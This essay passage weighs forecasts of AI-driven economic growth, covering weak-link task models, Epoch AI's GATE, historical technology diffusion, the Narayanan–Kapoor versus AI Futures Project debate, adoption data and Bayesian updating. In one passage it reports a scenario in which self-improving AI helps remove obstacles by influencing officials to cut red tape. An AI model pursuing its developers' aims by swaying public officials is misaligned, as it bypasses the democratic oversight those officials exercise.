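Another argument is that growth could accelerate without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough for firms to make a great many of them. Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and calculate that hardware to match it cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. At that cost, output in their model grows by more than 30% a year if the economy invests at least 20% of its income, as many rich countries have done. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations, the cost becomes $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. They expected hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would make up the tenfold difference in a little over eight years. They assume software as efficient as the brain and leave out the cost of robot bodies.

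Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument applies even if people keep some essential tasks. It uses a task model much like Jones and Tonetti's, but assumes that all the people and equipment released by automation can move to the remaining tasks. If AI does 90% of tasks infinitely well and σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a tenfold rise in the same case, because it leaves the remaining tasks with the resources they had before. A hundredfold gain is enough for about 18 years of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the gain might instead arrive slowly, and that treating AI as infinitely productive exaggerates the result when chip supply is limited.

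They say that only a σ below about one-third would prevent very large gains, and they think values that low are probably implausible. Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3 is below that threshold. Even at 0.3, automating 90% of tasks in Erdil and Besiroglu's version would raise output about 27-fold, enough for twelve years of explosive growth if the increase happened within that time. A low σ therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth by itself, but the speed of the transition matters more at 0.3 than at higher values.

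### Objections to the case for a break

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and find none decisive. One is that governments could restrict the training of AI systems or ban their use in places such as courts and hospitals. They reply that the money and military advantage at stake would make such limits hard to maintain worldwide. As a precedent, they cite England's bans on the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got the machines and blueprints out anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that countries struggle to keep a valuable technology from others, but much weaker evidence that they will let machines replace their own doctors and judges.

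Land and energy could also run short, since investment can't increase the planet's supply of either. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that people have built on only a small part of the habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold even if nobody used these resources more efficiently. These figures show what is physically available, but not how quickly anyone could build the power stations. On speed, they point out that China's economy has grown by about 15% in a single year and that AI would help with the construction.

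They take the possibility of slow automation more seriously. If full automation raised output 10,000-fold but took eighty years, average growth would be about 12% a year. They doubt it would take that long, because studies of AI development suggest a gap of at most thirty to forty years between the first noticeable economic effects and full automation. They add that when tasks depend on one another, automating the same number each year raises growth only a little at first and much more at the end, when the last weak links disappear. But this reply assumes that full automation eventually happens. If some tasks always need people, that late rise in growth never occurs.

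AI might also be hard to align, meaning that developers can't make it reliably do what people intend. People would then have to stay in charge of important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could plausibly prevent explosive growth if a quarter of tasks stayed with people and σ were about one-third, but they think both values are too pessimistic. Someone who accepts Jones and Tonetti's value for σ should therefore give this objection more weight than Erdil and Besiroglu do. Several of the other objections also become stronger when σ is low, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against multiplying the objections' probabilities as if they were independent.

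They think most of the objections are unlikely to succeed, but put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even. They think high confidence is unwarranted because the forecast applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### A model that grows too fast

Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review, later built a larger model called GATE. It links spending on chips and AI research to the number of tasks AI can do, and that number to output. Its default σ is about 0.61. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when it has automated between 50% and 70% of them.

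With its default settings, GATE predicts world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They therefore added three obstacles to the model: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who lose their tasks never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

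Potlogea and Ho conclude that weak links restrain growth less than sceptics believe, but their own investment figures are a reason for caution. GATE implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate project. Even such a huge investment would pay off in the model because AI could eventually do work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year. Adding the first two obstacles reduces the initial investment from 24% of world output to 15%. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the remaining gap. They suggest that the world may be investing too little and that investors may see something the model gets wrong.

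The second possibility deserves considerable weight, because GATE's fast growth depends partly on this investment. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model omits robotics, market power, and diffusion (the time firms need to put a technology to use). It also omits growth in total factor productivity, which would make growth faster still. GATE is useful for showing that weak links alone need not keep growth low, but much less useful for predicting when growth will rise.

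### Small estimates for the next ten years

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is often cited on the sceptical side. According to Jones and Tonetti, he expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years. Potlogea and Ho give his corresponding figure for US output as a total gain of less than 2%.

Acemoglu combines evidence on which tasks AI can affect with estimates of how much it reduces their cost. For example, if AI cut costs by a quarter on tasks that make up 4% of the economy, productivity would rise by 1%. In a reply the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and calculated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That adds up to about 7% over ten years, while Acemoglu's estimate for the same period is less than 1%.

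Both estimates stay within the historical range, and the difference between them has little to do with growth theory. It depends on how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each, which economists could settle with better data. The estimates are also of little use for the long run, because economists would have to redo them if AI became able to do many more tasks than they had counted.

### What the weak-link model leaves out

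The sharpest criticisms of Jones and Tonetti are about features of AI that their model leaves out. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, writes that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task together, whereas Coey expects firms to direct research at the bottlenecks, because that is where the most money is.

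But firms have always had that incentive, so the automation rate since 1950 already reflects whatever success they had in replacing their most expensive workers. Coey's point changes the forecast only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to automate than they used to be. That may well be true, but it needs separate evidence.

Coey also objects that the model has no separate feedback within AI research. In the model, ideas raise output, output pays for research, and research produces more ideas of every kind. An AI system that helps design its successor could improve much faster than the economy that pays for it, and a model with one general stock of ideas can't represent this. Because Jones and Tonetti's forecasts leave out such a process, they aren't evidence against it. Weak links elsewhere would still limit the gains from a faster process. By the earlier formula, software that improved itself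 without limit would add only a few per cent to output unless it also learned to do other work.

Some of Coey's other proposals would make less difference. He suggests adding a stock of digital workers that investment can increase. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, AI already counts as capital, and capital can take over any task at which it becomes cheap enough. A separate category of digital workers would speed up growth mainly if modelers also assumed that these workers could do more tasks or improve faster. Letting people and machines share a task would make more difference. In the current model, a better machine never makes a person better at the same task, although many people now use AI to do their own tasks better. If AI helped nurses and electricians work faster, productivity would also rise in the tasks that still need them.

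Finally, Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti fit their numbers to a period that was nearly over before AI became good at many kinds of work. He doubts, for example, that the difficulty of finding new ideas will stay the same when scientists can use AI to search and combine earlier research. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents the 2.5% forecast as a prediction about AI, but Jones and Tonetti describe it as a forecast of what would happen if AI automated work at the historical pace. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

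Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts most of the model but disputes its inputs. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that may need people for several decades, including running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring an old building. McCluskey predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth requires. He argues that σ stops mattering once no weak link depends on human labour, and that the model should produce his forecast if given his assumptions.

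He is probably right about the model, which makes it easier to see what he has to prove. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. For that share to fall to 5% by 2030, machines would have to take over about 19% of the remaining human tasks every year. That is eleven times the historical rate for private business and more than four times the rate in computer manufacturing. The share would reach 5% in about 2100 at the private business rate and in about 2055 at the computer manufacturing rate.

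### What each default rests on

| Model | σ | How quickly machines take over tasks | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, continuation | 0.3 | 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year at first | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, break | 0.3 | About 4% a year at first | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 0.45 to 0.87 considered plausible | AI can replace people in most or all tasks | Above 30% is plausible |
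| GATE, default settings | 0.61 | Depends on investment, starting at $25 trillion | 23% in 2027 |

The two forecasts by Jones and Tonetti use the same σ but differ in how fast machines improve, and therefore in how quickly they take over tasks. The slow forecast assumes that AI will continue the average record of private business, so an economist who cites it as evidence that AI will follow the historical pattern is citing an assumption. The case for a break has the same problem. Erdil and Besiroglu start from AI that can broadly replace people, and GATE also assumes that investors are willing to spend trillions to get it.

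The value of σ still affects how much evidence is needed. When it is low, partial automation has limited effects, so anyone predicting explosive growth has to show that AI will take over nearly every essential task within a decade or two. When it is higher, quickly automating half of all tasks may be enough. The best available estimates favour a value well below one, which helps the sceptics, but they don't reliably distinguish 0.3 from 0.6. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and several colleagues have since built a model in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

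A forecaster could therefore accept Jones and Tonetti's equations and still reject 2% growth as the default if there were good evidence that machines had begun to take over tasks several times faster than before. Jones and Tonetti's data can't show whether this has happened, because the series for private business ends in 2023 and those for most individual industries end in 2017.

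## How long earlier technologies took to matter, and whether AI is faster

How quickly machines take over tasks depends on what they can do and how long firms take to adopt them. With earlier general-purpose technologies, much of the delay came after the technology worked. Hanson and other sceptics expect the same with AI. Their favourite example is the electric motor, which American factories began using in the 1880s but which did little for productivity until the 1920s.

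### Why factories took forty years to electrify

The economic historian Paul David made the example of electricity famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". Three years earlier, the economist Robert Solow had remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites the article's figure that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting at the turn of the twentieth century, two decades after the light bulb was invented.

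Factories were only slightly further along, if at all. The early figures in the table come from *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), and those for 1919 and 1929 come from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

| Year | Share of US factories' mechanical power that was electric |
|---|---|
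| End of the 1880s | Well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | About 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

One cause of the delay was that the old factories still worked. An owner had already paid for the steam-powered plant, so a new electric plant had to cost less in total than the old one cost to run. Suppose the old plant makes a part for $8 in wages and fuel. A new one makes it for $6, plus $3 to pay back the cost of the building. That comes to $9, so the owner is better off keeping the old plant. If cheaper power and better methods cut the new plant's running cost to $4, the total falls to $7 and the old plant is worth replacing.

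Many owners who bought motors before the 1920s added them to their existing equipment. In this "group drive" system, each motor turned a section of overhead shafting, which drove several machines. The larger gains came with "unit drive", where every machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts to hold up, a factory could have lighter walls and a single storey, and engineers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials then moved through the factory faster, and firms could change one department without stopping the whole plant. Firms had to discover the best arrangements by trial and error in each industry, and then hire and train people differently.

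The gains were large when they came. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

They don't think electricity was the only cause, though. Regional power companies had cut their prices sharply in real terms from about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe had stopped, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Owners therefore had new reasons to save labour just as unit drive was making it possible. The forty-year delay depended on a war, immigration law and the regulation of utilities as well as on electric motors, so it is a shaky basis for a precise forecast about AI.

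Even with this surge, total factor productivity in the whole private economy rose about 22% over the 1920s, or 2% a year, which is far below explosive growth.

### Adoption lags across many technologies

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. This lag does not measure how heavily people in a country used the technology once it was adopted.

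Comin and Hobijn infer the lag from the shape of each country's usage curve. Use climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply probably started recently. A working version of their paper (Comin and Hobijn 2008) applies this method to steam and motor ships. The American curve fits a start in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Argentina's fits 1868, Japan's 1901 and Nigeria's 1959. The method often fails. Of 1,278 pairs of countries and technologies, 394 gave adoption dates more than ten years before the invention, and Comin and Hobijn left those out.

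Newer technologies spread faster, with the average lag falling by 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration started long before computers. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies for the World Intellectual Property Organization and found an average lag of 41 years.

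| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

"Past technologies took decades" is therefore a poor summary of the record on arrival times. But the decline in lags can't have continued in a straight line to generative AI. If we date generative AI from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and subtract 4.3 years per decade from the personal computer's 14-year lag, we get minus seven years. Fink and colleagues also fit a trend in which lags shrink by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, which gives about eight years for 2022. Their separate trends give ten years for rich countries and eight for poor ones, which would mean that poor countries now adopt first. This suggests that even the gentler trend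 doesn't hold as far as 2022.

Whether AI is faster also depends heavily on the start date. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, AI has already taken about as long as rail freight did.

A technology can arrive quickly and still take a long time to change how people work, so the shortest lags also need careful reading. Fink and colleagues measure the spread of 2G, 3G and 4G by how many people live within reach of a network, not how many use it. For technologies invented before 1990, they find that newer inventions reached developing countries sooner than older ones had, but that the gap in intensity of use between those countries and rich ones was wider.

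### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make productivity look worse before it looks better. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that a general-purpose technology requires firms to invest in things that statistics mostly miss, such as new business processes, staff training and managers' experience with the technology.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year, and it takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the business around AI. Statisticians record 90 units from 100 workers, a 10% fall in productivity. If they had counted the redesign as an investment worth what it cost, they would have recorded no fall. The next year all 100 workers are back, and the new process lets them make 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, although the firm makes only 15% more than it did at the start, and part of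 that 15% is the return on the uncounted investment. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly like a J. It disappears once firms' uncounted investment and the stock it has built up both stabilize.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the uncounted investment from share prices. If a firm buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by more than that, they attribute the difference, after allowing for the cost of installing equipment quickly, to the training and redesign that came with the computers. The method assumes that investors value firms correctly, which is a strong assumption during a boom in AI shares.

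Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) find that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level once the intangible investment tied to computer hardware and software is counted. If that gap built up over thirty or forty years, it amounts to 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points a year. An error of that size could hide a respectable productivity boom, but not growth anywhere near 30% a year.

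Some of the early losses are real. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used US Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 and found that factories adopting AI lost productivity at first. They observed the disruption directly in larger stocks of half-finished goods, purchases of industrial robots, and workers leaving. Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average, but an average that covers only those firms overstates what a factory should expect when it starts using AI.

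The data predate ChatGPT and concern AI in manufacturing, so they don't establish how an office will fare with a language model. They do show that the J-curve can occur with AI as well as with steam and dynamos.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor base their AI forecast on this history. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they predict that transformative economic effects will take decades. They offer this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word "normal" isn't meant to be dismissive.

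They separate three stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion spreads the products through society, and includes the changes to firms, laws and habits that must happen before the products do much good. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

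They argue that researchers have slowed invention by crowding around popular ideas, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades. They put little weight on this limit because they think their argument holds even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

The main limit on innovation is that many products can improve only through real-world use, where mistakes can have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than twenty years because developers couldn't safely put many cars on the road until earlier ones had performed well. Much of a firm's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning process in each industry or even each company.

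Safety concerns also slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of algorithms that predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A more complex tool, built by the health software company Epic to detect sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

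Some of their predictions are meant to test whether AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies. They expect AI to keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and people to spend a growing share of their work specifying, monitoring and controlling what AI does. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

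These last two predictions are the easiest to test, but they have little to do with growth. If an AI beat every team of human forecasters, it would refute the prediction about forecasting, but we would learn almost nothing about how long a hospital takes to redesign a ward. The prediction about costly mistakes is closer to the economic question, but it has no date or number attached, so both sides could claim to be right whether progress was slow or fast.

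In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their core view that there is a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society. They write that people who share this picture find the thesis "almost tautological", and they themselves call it "a very weak claim". They add that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

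This is candid, but it limits how much the view can support the default. Almost everyone can agree that AI affects the economy only after people use it, and that this takes several steps, but it doesn't follow that the steps take decades. The forecast of decades rests on the historical record and on the claim that better AI can't remove the obstacles, and it needs as much support as any other.

Narayanan and Kapoor do argue for that claim. They think many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology because of institutional obstacles, even though everyone can see the drawbacks. They also find that AI often speeds up steps that weren't causing delays, because earlier software had already sped them up. They think both sides in legal disputes may use AI to produce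 more work for each other. They admit that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

### The case that AI is abnormal

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander and others in the group reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. For example, a hospital buying a sepsis tool holds meetings, pays for the software, hires specialists to install it and trains its doctors, while a doctor with a question can type it into ChatGPT. The group cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals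 using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. They think language models spread this way because working with one is much like consulting an assistant, which people already know how to do.

Companies that adopt AI early can speed up adoption across an industry where they can take customers from cautious ones. A software company that halves its costs will force its rivals to follow. But a hospital can't win patients by skipping drug trials, and nobody can open a competing air traffic control system. If essential tasks limit total output, as in the weak-link models, the slowest industries matter more for growth than the fastest.

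The group's main argument avoids this objection by relying much less on ordinary firms. The adopters that matter most in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their newest models. If AI speeds up their research, it could become far more capable before most of the economy has adopted it. It could then help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. The group expected this loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. It conceded that factories would be harder, because someone has to build robots and refit buildings.

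So the two sides disagree less about the past than about whether much better AI could remove obstacles outside itself. This is hard to judge even for driverless cars. The AI Futures Project attributes the twenty years they needed to how inefficiently current AI learns from data, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. But learning to drive and proving that a car is safe are separate problems. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. Better learning doesn't reduce that number. A larger fleet would cover the distance sooner, and 10,000 cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would need about seven months. The limit is how many cars regulators allow on the road before they are proven safe, a political decision that AI might or might not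 influence.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they thought he had misunderstood what the disagreement was about. They have still debated the *AI 2027* team repeatedly, and the two groups began drafting a joint statement of what they agree on.

### Adoption figures and what they measure

Each side has become more confident in its view of how fast AI is spreading as more data have appeared, mostly because the sides count different things.

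A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which both sides cite, found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached only 20% within three years of the first mass-market model, so by this measure AI spread at least twice as fast. But most people used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The economists later put that share at 4.1% for late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025.

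AI could be spreading twice as fast as the personal computer did, or no faster, depending on whether we count users or hours. When personal computers were at a similar age, 20% of adults had taken them up. If those adults worked as much as everyone else, they would have matched AI's 5.7% of work hours by using their computers for a little over eleven hours of a 40-hour week. Typists and bookkeepers may well have done so, but someone with a computer at home for games did not. Narayanan and Kapoor add that computers were expensive, while chatbots cost little or nothing, so the number of users is weaker evidence of how much people value AI.

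Counting hours of use has its own weakness, since it can understate a technology's effect. The AI Futures Project points out that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has transformed shopping. The measure becomes less useful as AI gets better at working alone, because an agent that works all night on one instruction may take only a minute of its user's time.

| What is counted | Share | Date |
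|---|---|---|
| US adults using generative AI | 40% | August 2024 |
| US work hours spent using it | 4.1% | Late 2024 |
| US work hours spent using it | 5.7% | Mid-2025 |
| US factories using any AI | 22.8% | 2021 |
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | About 17% | March 2026 |
| ChatGPT users who used a "thinking" model on a given day | Under 1% | About a year after release |

The figure for factories comes from *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants. The factory figure is higher than the figure for all firms nearly five years later, mainly because the surveys ask different questions of different businesses. When McElheran and colleagues weighted plants by how intensively they used AI, adoption was far lower than 22.8%.

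To counter the AI Futures Project's 76% figure for doctors, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. People on either side of the debate can find a survey of how many doctors "use AI" that supports their argument.

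Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Facebook or Netflix did. Two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work, and many early users were just curious. They noted that a year later the number had only doubled. Growth has since sped up, and more than a billion people now use AI.

Before the debate over AI, David had to defend his comparison between dynamos and computers against people who thought computers were spreading much faster. By one measure they were right. Electricity took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of factories' mechanical power, while computers took about 18 years to make the same rise in their share of the services from business equipment. David replied that the computer measure adjusted for improving quality and the electricity measure did not. He preferred to compare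 computers with the motors that drove individual machines and tools. The motors' share of factory power grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, and the computers' share grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. The rates are close, but David chose the measure and the years, and shares that start near zero can easily grow this fast for a while.

The growth of AI's share of work hours allows a similarly wide range of forecasts. The share rose from 4.1% to 5.7% in about nine months. If it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year, people will use AI for half of all work hours in about 2046. If it keeps growing by the same proportion each year, they will reach that level in about 2030. Either growth pattern is compatible with the early part of an S-shaped curve.

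Even fast adoption would raise output only modestly unless AI also becomes more useful per hour of use. The estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor quote imply that AI saves about a quarter of the time people spend using it, so using it for 5.7% of work hours would raise labour productivity by about 1.4%. At the same rate, using it in every working hour would raise productivity by roughly 25%. Spread over ten years, that would add a little over two percentage points to annual productivity growth.

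### Whether AI agents would remove the delay

AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, might do some of the reorganising themselves, unlike a dynamo, which could not redesign a factory. For example, an agent can study how an office handles its invoices, write down the unwritten rules, build new software and move the records across. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor considered unreliability a major barrier to useful agents.

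Several of the old causes of delay are already weaker. Most offices have computers and an internet connection, so they can start using AI without waiting for a power station or buying a new building. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it mostly makes AI feel faster, because people now have to decide whether to use each new feature the day it appears, whereas they could once wait for prices to fall.

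Replacing old equipment may be quicker too. In the earlier example, the owner scrapped the steam plant once the total cost of a new one fell below the cost of running the old one. Much of an office's old equipment is software, which AI agents make cheaper to replace. If agents also do the work for much less than employees cost, more firms will save money by switching. The effect is smaller for a steel mill, because its equipment is physical machinery.

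How much time agents would save depends on how much of the delay is work they can do. American factories took about thirty years to go from 5% electric power to nearly 80%. If a similar change would otherwise take thirty years today, and agents did half of the work of reorganising ten times faster, it would take sixteen and a half years. If they sped up 90% of the work by the same amount, it would take under six. The steps they can't speed up include negotiating with staff, changing a law, waiting for a trial to finish, deciding who is liable when an agent makes a mistake, and getting people to sign a contract, which may take months even if an agent drafts it in a minute.

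New firms could avoid many of these steps because they have no old departments to redesign. Owners of new plants in the 1920s had a similar advantage and could start with unit drive. Suppose firms built around AI begin with 1% of an industry's sales. If their share doubles every year, they pass half in less than six years. If it doubles every three years, they need about seventeen. Software and online services could plausibly follow the faster path, because customers can switch in an afternoon. Hospitals, schools and power companies need licences, buildings and public trust, and their customers often have no alternative. For these industries, the record of earlier technologies is still a reasonable guide to how long AI will take. For work that people do entirely on computers, in markets open to new firms, the default assumption that AI will take several decades depends on obstacles that AI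 agents may be able to remove.

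## How strong the evidence has to be

Suppose a large accounting firm hands half its work to AI agents next year. Someone who expects AI to break the pattern will call this confirmation, and a sceptic will call it one firm. How far the news should move either of them depends on how probable they thought a break was beforehand. It also depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the news is if a break is coming than if it isn't. Bayes's rule, a basic result of probability theory, combines the two:

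new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 2% probability means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Someone who starts with a 2% probability that AI will break the pattern needs evidence that is 49 times more likely if it will than if it won't before they should think a break is as likely as not.

Single findings are rarely that strong. Suppose the chance of seeing such an accounting firm is 90% if a break is coming. It might still be 60% if AI is following the path of the computer, since computers also took over whole departments of clerical work. The ratio is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises a 2% probability of a break only to 3%. Ten findings of this strength would give a combined ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises 2% to 54%.

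Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are independent, meaning that once we know whether a break is coming, learning one finding doesn't change the probability of another. Ten record scores on AI benchmarks are rarely independent. Suppose all ten scores rise if a developer releases a much better model and none rises otherwise, and that such a release has a 90% chance under a break and a 60% chance without one. Each record then has a ratio of 1.5, but the ten together also have a ratio of 1.5, because after the first record the other nine add no information. The probability of a break rises only to 3%. With most real collections of evidence, the probability falls between 3% and 54%, and it is easy to overestimate because so many findings about AI trace back to the same few companies and models.

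| Starting probability of a break | Ratio needed for even odds | Probability after evidence with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 1% |
| 2% | 49 | 17% |
| 3.8% (Laplace's rule, 24 technologies, no breaks) | 25 | 29% |
| 14% (Laplace's rule, five technologies, no breaks) | 6 | 63% |

Two people can agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, use it correctly, and still reach probabilities of 1% and 63% because they started from different priors. Arguing further about the quality of the evidence won't resolve their disagreement.

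### Evidence that both sides expected

Flat productivity figures are weak evidence against a break, though they are often cited as evidence, because their likelihood ratio is close to one. Someone who expects AI to follow the pattern of electricity might give a 90% chance to ordinary productivity growth in the first five years, since firms have to reorganise and the J-curve can hide early gains. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development before most firms have adopted it might give it an 80% chance. The ratio is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, which lowers a 10% probability of a break to 9%.

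The same figures are much stronger evidence against predictions of an early boom. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a break, with four points for one that would be obvious by the end of 2027 and six for a later one. If 2027 ends with ordinary growth, the four points are eliminated. That leaves six points for a later break and 90 for no break, so the chance of a break falls to 6/96, or just over 6%. Ordinary growth would also contradict the default projection of GATE, Epoch AI's growth model, which puts world growth in 2027 at 23%.

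A forecaster cannot count every possible result as evidence for their view. Their starting probability must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. If a productivity boom would raise their probability that AI will break the pattern, the absence of a boom must lower it, at least slightly. Some optimists violate this rule by counting both results in favour of a break, treating weak productivity as the bottom of the J-curve and strong productivity as the break itself. Sceptics violate it too if they take weak figures as proof that AI is overrated but would dismiss strong ones as another late-1990s episode.

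Very strong evidence is something the default nearly rules out. Say there is a 20% chance that world output will grow by 10% a year for two years running within the next decade if a break is coming, and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. Seeing that growth would give a likelihood ratio of 200, enough to raise someone's probability of a break from 2% to 80%. But this evidence would arrive only after the break had begun. Earlier signs usually have smaller ratios, because a break and a normal technology look much alike at first.

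### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

Sceptics often argue that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", a phrase the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*. The idea is much older. David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony can't establish a miracle unless it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Laplace wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proof it needs.

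Laplace illustrated the point with a witness who is right nine times out of ten. Someone draws a ball from an urn holding 999 black balls and one white ball, and the witness reports that it was white. The witness is nine times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, but the odds of drawing the white ball were 1 to 999. The chance that the ball was white is therefore 9/1008, or less than 1%.

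In a companion example, the urn holds 1,000 numbered balls and the same witness reports number 79. Drawing that ball was just as improbable as drawing the white one, yet the report is still 90% likely to be right. A mistaken witness could have named any of 999 wrong numbers and was very unlikely to name 79, so the report is about 9,000 times as likely if ball 79 was drawn as if it was not.

Extraordinary evidence, then, is evidence that would rarely turn up if the claim were false, whether or not it is dramatic. An impressive demonstration by a company that sells AI is more like the report of the white ball, since companies would stage such demonstrations whether or not a break was coming. If a dull table of output by industry matched a detailed forecast made five years earlier, that would be more like the report of number 79, because a mistaken forecast could have missed in many ways.

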